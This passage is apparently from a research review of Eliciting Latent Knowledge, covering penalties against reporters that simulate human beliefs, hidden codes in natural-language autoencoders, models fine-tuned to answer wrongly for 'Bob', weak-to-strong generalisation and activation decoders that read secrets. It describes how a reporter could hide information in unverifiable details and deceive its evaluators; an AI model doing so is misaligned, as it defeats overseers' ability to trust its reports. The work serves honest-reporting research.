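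Entrants suggested restricting the wording, asking questions with few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising answers that are long, unpredictable or don't sound human. They acknowledge that these penalties don't stop a subtler reporter that encodes information in its choice among the many complete stories that fit the footage. For instance, it could encode information in invented events on the far side of the Moon or in its answer about whether anyone has tampered with the camera. ARC gave these proposals prizes because defeating them required the extra assumption that a reporter can do this efficiently.

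That assumption doesn't depend on the translator's length. An honest answer gives the second AI only what is true in human terms. The second AI's task may require much more information, which an answer in code can provide.

A recent method gives a reporter almost exactly this reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, to recover the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that both models first train on summaries written by Anthropic's Claude, because training was unstable without this step.

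These descriptions can reveal information that a model doesn't give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the request, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the original text. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that, over the usual training, the descriptions include more and more unsupported details even as they become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

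In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) also found hidden codes. He trained verbalisers and reconstructors on short texts made by filling in a template, so he knew every fact the activations could contain. In all five standard runs, the pair developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When he swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

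A linear probe, which is a very short translator, could read one of the facts perfectly from the activations. Yet that fact appeared correctly in the descriptions only 44–96% of the time, depending on the run. This supports the view that a short translation is not enough to prevent hidden messages.

However, storing facts in a simple form inside the model may help. When Dingeto trained the underlying model to keep chosen facts readable by a linear probe, new verbalisers stated those facts correctly almost every time and the codes disappeared. But his templates contained few facts, so there was little else to communicate. In Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, a probe could read the chosen content reliably, but a new verbaliser stated it correctly only 44–46% of the time.

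*ELK Proposal* instead suggests making the predictor do part of its computation inside a fixed copy of the human net. The predictor translates its state into the human net, runs that net for a while, and translates the result back. Honest translation should help the human net do useful work. Gao objected, as ARC does elsewhere, that translation probably takes more work as the predictor grows. A short translator would answer that objection.

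It would not answer Hubinger's objection that the predictor could send the human net footage from imaginary extra cameras. The footage would be accurate and useful in training, but a theft that could fool those cameras too would go unreported. ARC gives a more extreme case, in which the predictor describes an imaginary room containing a computer, so that the human net uses its computation to work out what the computer would calculate.

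### The penalty that shared concepts could undo

Christiano and colleagues compare a translator to a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would give nonsense in a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. They therefore suggest penalising reporters that work with many predictors, by minimising

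length(r) + log₂(number of predictors that r works with)

The second term measures how much information about the predictor is still missing once the reporter is known. A translator that works with few predictors reveals a lot about the one it was made for, so the bits that specify the translator also help to specify the predictor. Trainers can't count all possible predictors, but they could estimate this term by searching for the simplest alternative predictor that works with the same reporter.

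ARC's counterexample is a simulator that memorises the predictor. Before each answer, it runs a random check on the predictor and outputs nonsense if the predictor isn't the one it memorised, so it works with only that predictor. Memorising a complicated predictor adds as many bits to the simulator as it saves in describing the predictor. But if the predictor has a short description, as the Game of Life predictor does, no reporter can save many bits by revealing it, so a long translator cannot make up for its length.

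A short translator doesn't need this saving. But if many predictors share our concepts, the same translator may work with many of them, and it then loses the saving. The table uses invented figures, in bits, and assumes the simulator reveals nothing about the predictor. The net figure is a reporter's length minus what it reveals about the predictor.

| Predictor | Translator's length | What it reveals about the predictor | Translator's net cost | Simulator's net cost |
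|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated, with unfamiliar concepts | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Describable in 3,000 bits, with unfamiliar concepts | 10,000 | at most 3,000 | at least 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Complicated, with shared concepts stored in its own way | 1,200 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Complicated, with shared concepts stored in a standard way | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The translator is far shorter in the last row than in the first, but it loses to the simulator. The penalty no longer favours the translator, so only the two lengths matter.

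Whether this would happen depends on how predictors store their concepts. Two networks may both represent diamonds but use different coordinates, and a translator made for one would fail on the other. Dingeto found that linear probes stopped working after the model had trained for another 1,500 steps. But a linear adjustment, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases he tested.

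Contest entrants proposed a stronger version of the penalty, which applies to reporters that trainers can easily adapt to other predictors. This version would penalize Dingeto's probes even though they don't transfer unchanged, so the direct translator could more easily lose its advantage over the human simulator.

There is some evidence that verbalisers transfer as well. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that a verbaliser and its reconstructor could be reused on lightly retrained versions of the original model, with noticeably worse reconstruction only for the largest model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Anurin's finding that another model's reconstructor can use a verbaliser's descriptions, but loses about 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.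 But those descriptions relied heavily on invented quotations from the input, so their success across models may come from a shared summary of the text rather than a shared way of storing concepts.

### Comparing the penalties

The last column of the table is this reference's own inference. It assumes that the predictor has a variable for the diamond that is easy to find and decode.

| Penalty or reward | Counterexample | What the counterexample assumes | Effect of shared concepts (own inference) |
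|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise computation time | Inference in the human net is easy on the training cases | Translation takes longer than that inference | Largely repairs the penalty |
| Penalise use of late variables | The reporter answers once it knows what people will believe | Belief is sometimes settled before the fact | The counterexample survives |
| Penalise working with many predictors | A simulator that memorises the predictor | The translator is long and the predictor has a short description | Weakens the counterexample, but may leave the penalty without a purpose |
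| Penalise inconsistency across inputs | A simulator that hides its inconsistencies | Hiding them is cheaper than translating | Weakens the counterexample |
| Reward varied answers | A simulator with a random seed | Simulation is much simpler and faster than translation | Weakens the counterexample if the reward is small |
| Reward being useless for predicting people | An obfuscated simulator | Simulation is much simpler and faster than translation | Weakens the counterexample, but the translator may also fail the test |
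| Reward being useful to another AI | Hidden messages in the answers | The reporter can efficiently encode information in details people can't check | The counterexample survives, though simple storage may help |

Trainers can use more than one of these penalties. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as suspicious if any reporter detected tampering. This works only if reporters have no incentive to raise false alarms, so rewarding them for varied answers would be a poor choice.

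## What reporters learn in experiments

Arguments about Δ matter only if training favors the simpler of two reporters that fit the labels equally well. Neural networks do tend to learn simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that networks fit simple functions earlier in training than complicated ones, and that randomly set weights are more likely to produce simple functions. It is less clear that "simple" in these results means having a short description.

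### When a network pays for a better fit

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether description length predicts which features a network relies on. They treat learning as the problem of sending someone N labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a model p and then whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions. Leaving aside noise that no model could predict, the message has length

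L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. A complex model that predicts better than a simple one becomes the cheaper choice when N exceeds

[L(complex) − L(simple)] / [D(simple) − D(complex)]

This is the same trade-off as in the earlier calculation for label errors. For the language-model example there, the formula gives a switch at about 11,100 labels, close to the 11,200 found by listing the errors.

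Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. A network had to judge whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the correct label, but each image also had a colour that was easy to use and usually less reliable. In some experiments, they added a watermark that predicted the label very well, but only for a network that had memorised a large bank of patterns. They trained networks from scratch on datasets of many sizes, then broke the link between the label and one clue at a time to see which clue each network was using.

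The networks relied on colour when they had little data and moved to shape when they had more. When watermarks were available, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell, because memorising the watermark patterns became worthwhile with a large dataset. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks moved from one clue to another gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they switch all at once.

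Like a model of the labeller's habits, the watermark improves the fit to the training labels but fails elsewhere. These results support the claim that adding imperfect labels can push training away from the translator. Marty and colleagues note that limiting the data can protect a network from such features.

These experiments are weaker evidence about perfect labels, where the reporters differ only in length. The switches happened because one clue predicted the labels better than another. The study did not test networks on two clues that fitted every label and differed only in length.

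### What is simple for a network

Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) using prequential coding. They train a network on a few labels, measure how many bits it needs to encode the next batch, add that batch to the training data and repeat. The length of the final model is the total number of extra bits that the earlier, less trained models needed compared with the final one. If the excess averages half a bit per label over the first 2,000 labels and then disappears, the model's length is about 1,000 bits. By this measure, a function is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

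Such a function may not have a short program, and even a short program can be hard to learn. An example is a function that determines whether an odd number of 20 particular switches are on in a row of 1,000. Specifying which 20 takes about 138 bits, and the rest of the program fits on one line. But if the switches are random, no smaller group of the 20 gives any information about the answer, and gradient descent is notoriously bad at learning functions of this kind. Gao made the same point about translators in reply to Burns.

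The stand-ins for length that trainers can compute also give different results. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) lists two common ones, the number of parameters and the size of the weights. If trainers use the same architecture for the translator and the simulator, counting parameters cannot separate them, because both have the same number. The size of the weights can separate them, and Christiano and colleagues penalise it in their pseudocode.

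Recent theory gives that penalty more support than it had in 2021. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the size of the weights is already a strong prior for short programs. It also cites a proof by Jacot that ties the size of the weights to the size of a binary circuit. Program length and circuit size are different measures of simplicity, because a circuit needs a gate for every step of a calculation, while a short program can run for a long time. If circuit size is the better guide, a simulator that does its own inference needs gates for every step, while one that reads a finished belief from the predictor needs almost none. The theorems concern the smallest weights that fit the data, and gradient descent may not find them.

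Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of programming language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that measures of length for transformers, the standard architecture of language models, can have guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity. These guarantees hold only up to an additive constant, which is harmless for very long descriptions but could easily be larger than a 900-bit difference between two reporters.

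Fine-tuning changes the language in which features are described, because it starts from a network that has already learned a good deal of structure. Marty and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained network to need fewer bits, and fewer examples, to learn a complex feature. The number of bits is then close to the feature's description length given the predictor. This reduction applies to whatever pretraining has taught the network, including what people tend to believe. Marty and colleagues used networks with random initial weights in their experiments, so they did not measure how the reduction would differ between the direct translator and a reporter that says what people would believe.

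### Models that know better than they answer

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks to create 96 "quirky" models, whose answers can differ from their internal knowledge. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, they learned to answer Bob's prompts based only on whether words such as "not" and "never" appeared.

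The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from prompts with Alice's name, using the easiest quarter of the questions, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's name. Alice's answers are correct, so a probe could fit the training data by learning either to detect correct answers or to predict the model's output. On the test prompts, the first kind of probe would still be right, while the second would give Bob's answers.

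Mallen and colleagues score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one. They report the share of the gap recovered,

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them when only the name changed. When the questions were also harder than any in training, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.87. Recovery was better with more capable base models.

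The choice of layer mattered a lot. Probes on the middle layers usually continued to report the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe performed nearly as well as the best one on Alice's easy questions. This rule doesn't require examples of Bob's errors, so trainers could use it when they don't know where a model's answers go wrong. It works because the model computes the truth before it computes what to say. That order can be reversed, as in ARC's example of a thief who tampers with the camera in advance.

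Contrast-consistent search rarely followed Bob in any layer, but it was less accurate to begin with. It got much worse when the researchers trained it on every question instead of only the easy ones, so learning without labels gave it no advantage.

These results are encouraging, but the truth was unusually easy to find in these models. They had learned about sums and sentences in pretraining, and learned Bob's mistakes only later, in a brief fine-tuning. Most of that fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, probes recovered less of the gap. Probes also recovered less when the wording of the questions varied, though putting the varied text inside a standard question fixed this. A language model would learn what people believe during pretraining, when it also learns the truth, rather than in a later fine-tuning as with Bob's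 mistakes.

Also, the alternative to the truth that the probes could have learned was what the model would say, rather than what a labeller would believe. Bob never labelled anything for the probes. A closer analogue of the human simulator would need a labeller whose judgement the model could predict and who had been right throughout training.

The researchers also tried to detect dishonest answers without correcting them. They recorded how the probes in every layer responded to Alice's easy questions and flagged any later response that fell far outside this pattern. The method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. An owner warned in this way about a SmartVault plan could reject it without knowing what had happened to the diamond.

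### Students that outperform their supervisors

Mallen and colleagues gave their probes correct labels. In 2023, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues studied training on labels with mistakes throughout. They fine-tuned a weak model on a task, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a stronger model on those labels. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model that learned only from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the gap between them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. If the strong model had simply fitted its labels, it would have repeated the weak model's errors.

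One of their experiments bears closely on shared concepts. They first trained the strong student model on unlabeled material related to the task, to make the relevant concept more prominent. According to Harris and colleagues, this reliably improved the student's ability to recover the correct answers. The supervisor's labels were as bad as before, so making the concept more prominent helped despite the bad labels. Students still copied some of their supervisors' errors.

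Most later theory gives the same answer, that students ignore the teacher's errors when they are hard to fit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* groups the usual explanations by what keeps the student from fitting those errors: its greater capacity, stronger regularisation, or early stopping. It also proposes a mechanism that requires none of these and depends on how many examples the teacher labels.

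*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes early stopping in a simplified network. The student learns the components of the teacher's function in order from simple to complex. If training stops at the right time, the student has learned the components up to the complexity of the true function and has hardly begun on the rest. It therefore avoids the teacher's mistakes that are more complex than the true function, but early stopping does not protect it from simpler ones.

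Another approach relates the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the usual inequality as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

where misfit measures the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a residual. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.11. A perfect simulator of the teacher has no misfit, so the inequality promises no improvement. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports that observed gains do correlate with misfit, but notes that much of this theory does not guarantee that ordinary gradient-based training will produce them. In ELK, trainers could measure the misfit but not ε, since they would need to know when the student was right to disagree.

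More labels do not solve the problem if the errors are systematic. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, within its framework, that brief training on biased labels does not converge on the correct function as the data grow. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Weak-to-strong generalisation is possible despite this theorem only because real students don't earn the highest possible reward for matching their labels. Training improvements that bring them closer to it could remove the benefit.

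*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning from the original experiments that a strong model could learn to imitate its supervisor's errors when they are easy to learn. The analogy with human supervisors is weakest here. A strong language model has had little reason to learn which questions GPT-2 gets wrong, so imitating GPT-2 means learning something new. But it has read a vast amount of text by people who share the human labellers' misconceptions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a simulator that has to build its own model of the supervisor than about one that can reuse the predictor's model.

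*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a remedy for a related failure, in which the labels favour misleading features of the data. It retrains the student on the examples the student is most confident about, and reports experiments on real and synthetic classification tasks. This remedy would be less useful for the vault, because a simulator is most confident about perfect footage.

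### Decoders that answer questions about activations

A linear probe answers one fixed question, but ARC's reporter has to answer any question in ordinary language. LatentQA, a line of work that Pan and colleagues began in 2024, trains language models to do this. The trained model, called the decoder, receives another model's activations and a question about them, and replies in words.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of this kind on about a million examples. They put placeholders in the decoder's prompt and added the other model's activations at those positions, scaled to match the decoder's own. Some training questions were about hidden instructions, such as what tone the model was told to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. A third task, which needs no human labels, was to predict the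 words just before or after the passage that produced the activations.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a particular word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. In another, a model followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. None of the oracles had trained on activations from a model with a secret. More varied training data generally improved the results, as one would expect from simplicity arguments if variety rules out narrow tricks.

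But a decoder can be right without reading anything the model has inferred. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as text inversion, in which the decoder reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that text alone. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested how much of earlier decoders' apparent success this could explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025).

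Li and colleagues began with a standard benchmark of simple facts, such as a country's currency. A LatentQA decoder built on Llama 3.1 answered 64% of the questions correctly, and so did Llama 3.1 itself when given the original text instead of the activations. With Ministral, another language model, the decoder answered 61% correctly, compared with 68% for the model given only the text. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on these reconstructions were about as accurate as the decoder's on most tasks, which shows that the activations held enough of the text for a decoder to answer by reconstructing it.

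Testing whether decoders work this way requires facts that the examined model has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people, gave them attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and fine-tuned a model on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes matched what one might guess from the names. The second shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used imaginary attributes. The table gives the accuracy for country of origin.

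| Attributes | Language model given only the text | LatentQA decoder given the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Match the names | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled among people | 2% | 3% |
| Imaginary | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when it could guess the answer. When it was given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones that model had learned. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with a decoder that knew about the invented people and an examined model that did not. The decoder still answered 12–45% of questions about them correctly, depending on the attribute.

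This failure has the same structure as the human simulator. The decoder recovers the text from the activations and interprets it with its own knowledge, just as the simulator recovers the footage and interprets it with the human net. In both cases, training cannot expose the shortcut while that knowledge agrees with the predictor's, and errors appear when the predictor has information that the decoder or the human net lacks. But while the simulator reports what a human would conclude, the decoder reports its own conclusions from the text, so it can be wrong even if the human labels contain no mistakes.

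The shuffled facts are particularly informative about shared concepts. Both models had the concept of a country, had learned about the same countries and used the same words for them, but this was not enough to make the decoder report what the other model had learned. The imaginary attributes are less informative because a decoder is unlikely to produce a word it was never trained on.

The activations may also not have contained the answers in a readable form, which would explain part of the result. When Li and colleagues trained the decoder on the same imaginary world as the model it examined, its accuracy rose to 15–33%. A linear probe did about as well, at 18–38%, so a better decoder might have found little more.

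Text inversion explains the Activation Oracles' successes less well, because the secret words did not appear in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also say that their oracles recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into a model. Decoders with more varied training may therefore rely less on their own knowledge. But when an oracle finds the secret word only 21% of the time, someone who didn't already know the word would have trouble telling which answers to trust.

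### Training with a description of the evaluator

Harris and colleagues tried to use a model's ability to simulate its evaluators. In Evaluation-Conditioned Training (ECT), each training example includes a description of the evaluator who judges the answer. After training, the trainers give the model a description of a better evaluator than any they had. If the model has learned how its answers should depend on the description, it may give the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward.

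They tested the idea on two tasks. For political writing, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on responses from four perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, each labelled with its perspective. They then asked for responses under a new label, "unbiased". For arithmetic, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5, a small language model, to check a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. The prompt included the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which ranged from 33% to 100% during training and was 0% in the main test.

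Each experiment had two baselines. One used no descriptions, and the other used the same descriptions in random order, to check whether the extra text mattered by itself. Harris and colleagues repeated the political training with five random seeds and the arithmetic training with nine.

| Measure | No description | Shuffled descriptions | ECT | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political responses | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
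| Wrong sums approved | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

The figures for approval and accuracy add up to about 100%, so the approvals appear to be a share of all the problems. If so, the baselines approved nearly every wrong answer, since half of the sums were wrong. ECT more than halved these approvals on average, but the runs varied widely. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, while in the other three it approved wrong answers about as often as before.

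In the political task, ECT undid only part of the damage from the biased training. The original model was more even-handed than any of the fine-tuned ones, though it also refused more often. Harris and colleagues treat the gains as directional because the grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training responses.

The arithmetic task looks more like ELK, but its rewards still favored the truth in half the training range. When the user's sum was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The description gave the user's suggestibility as s divided by 1.5, so correcting the user earned more whenever the stated figure was below about 67%. The model therefore only had to continue a pattern that training had already rewarded. Without a description, agreeing and disagreeing earned the same on average, which may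 explain why the baseline kept its earlier behavior.

A vault's owner could not set up the same rewards for undetectable tampering, because somebody has to know the truth to reward it. The owner could still have evaluators of varying skill label easy cases, and then describe to the model an evaluator who is never fooled. The model might take this to mean the truth, or it might predict what the most careful real inspector would believe and keep approving thefts that no inspector could detect. Harris and colleagues raise a version of this worry, that a model may connect the descriptions to the evaluations it has encountered and discount an imaginary one. They think a model would give the description some weight, but they are unsure.

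Natural abstraction would help here if "what happened to the diamond" is a simpler continuation of the series of evaluators than "what the best inspector would say". ECT does not test this, because a perfect checker's verdicts on one-digit sums always match the truth.

### The missing experiment

The table compares the experiments on three conditions that a test of the natural abstraction argument would need to meet. The judgements about the last two conditions are inferences from the experiments' set-ups.

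| Experiment | Did the researchers know the right answer? | Did the models share the concept? | Was a simulator a live alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Yes | Almost certainly | Partly: a probe could predict the model's output, but not a labeller's beliefs |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Yes | Probably | Yes, but the supervisor's errors may have been costly to learn |
| Activation Oracles on secret words | Yes | Yes | Weakly, because the text did not contain the word |
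| Decoders on shuffled facts | Yes | Yes | Yes, using the decoder's own knowledge |
| ECT on sums | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the truth also earned more in half the training range |
| ECT on politics | No single right answer | Probably | Yes, in the form of a partisan evaluator |

In nearly every case the concept was an ordinary human one that the models already had. None of the experiments compared it with a less natural concept, so they can't show whether naturalness affected the results. Some come close to such a comparison. Marty and colleagues changed how many watermark patterns a network had to memorise, which varied the length of one clue and left the other clues unchanged, but they used networks with no prior training. In the weak-to-strong experiments, unlabelled training made a concept more prominent while the kind of labels stayed the same. It may also have changed how easily the student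 could imitate its supervisor, and nobody separated the two effects.

A direct test would vary how natural a concept is while holding fixed the labels and the amount of computation the simulator needs. One could run it in a simulated vault, where the predictor would forecast a camera's footage and the readings of 16 other sensors. A viewer would see only the footage and use a fixed rule to judge whether the diamond was there. The researchers would know the truth in every episode because they wrote the simulation.

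They would then build several versions of the vault with the same footage, viewer's rule and training labels, changing only how the sensors depended on the diamond. In the most natural version, any one of the 16 sensors would show whether the diamond was there, which is the redundancy that natural latents require. In other versions, finding out would require combining four of the readings, or all 16. A predictor might not track the diamond at all in the least natural version, so the researchers would have to check with a probe trained on the truth and leave out any predictor that didn't track it.

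The researchers could use prequential coding to measure how hard each reporter is to learn. For every predictor, they would train one reporter on the truth and another on the viewer's beliefs, using data that includes episodes with undetectable tampering, and compare how many examples each needed. The difference would estimate Δ. Trainers of a real system could not make this measurement because it requires labels they lack.

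For the main test, the researchers would train many new reporters on episodes without hidden tampering, where the truth and the viewer's belief agree. They would then measure what share of them reported the truth when tampering fooled the viewer. If the case for the translator is right, this share should rise as the diamond becomes a more natural concept, and it should pass one half roughly where the estimate of Δ changes sign. If the translator became much easier to learn but the share did not rise, something other than length would be determining which reporter training finds.

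The simulator might also become easier to learn along with the translator, even though nothing about the viewer had changed. That would be a failure of the design, but an informative one, because we would expect it if better concepts of the room also made it easier to work out what a viewer would think. Another version could train the predictor to forecast the viewer's judgements as well as the sensor readings. The predictor would then have to learn the viewer's mistakes, and the researchers could make the simulator easier to learn step by step while keeping the concept of the diamond equally natural.

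A viewer who follows a fixed rule is far simpler than a person, so the lengths in such a vault would not carry over to a real one. But the experiment would test the step from a natural concept to an honest reporter, which the optimistic argument depends on and existing work has not tested. Friedl and colleagues have asked for this general kind of research, including models with hidden knowledge and studies of how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones.
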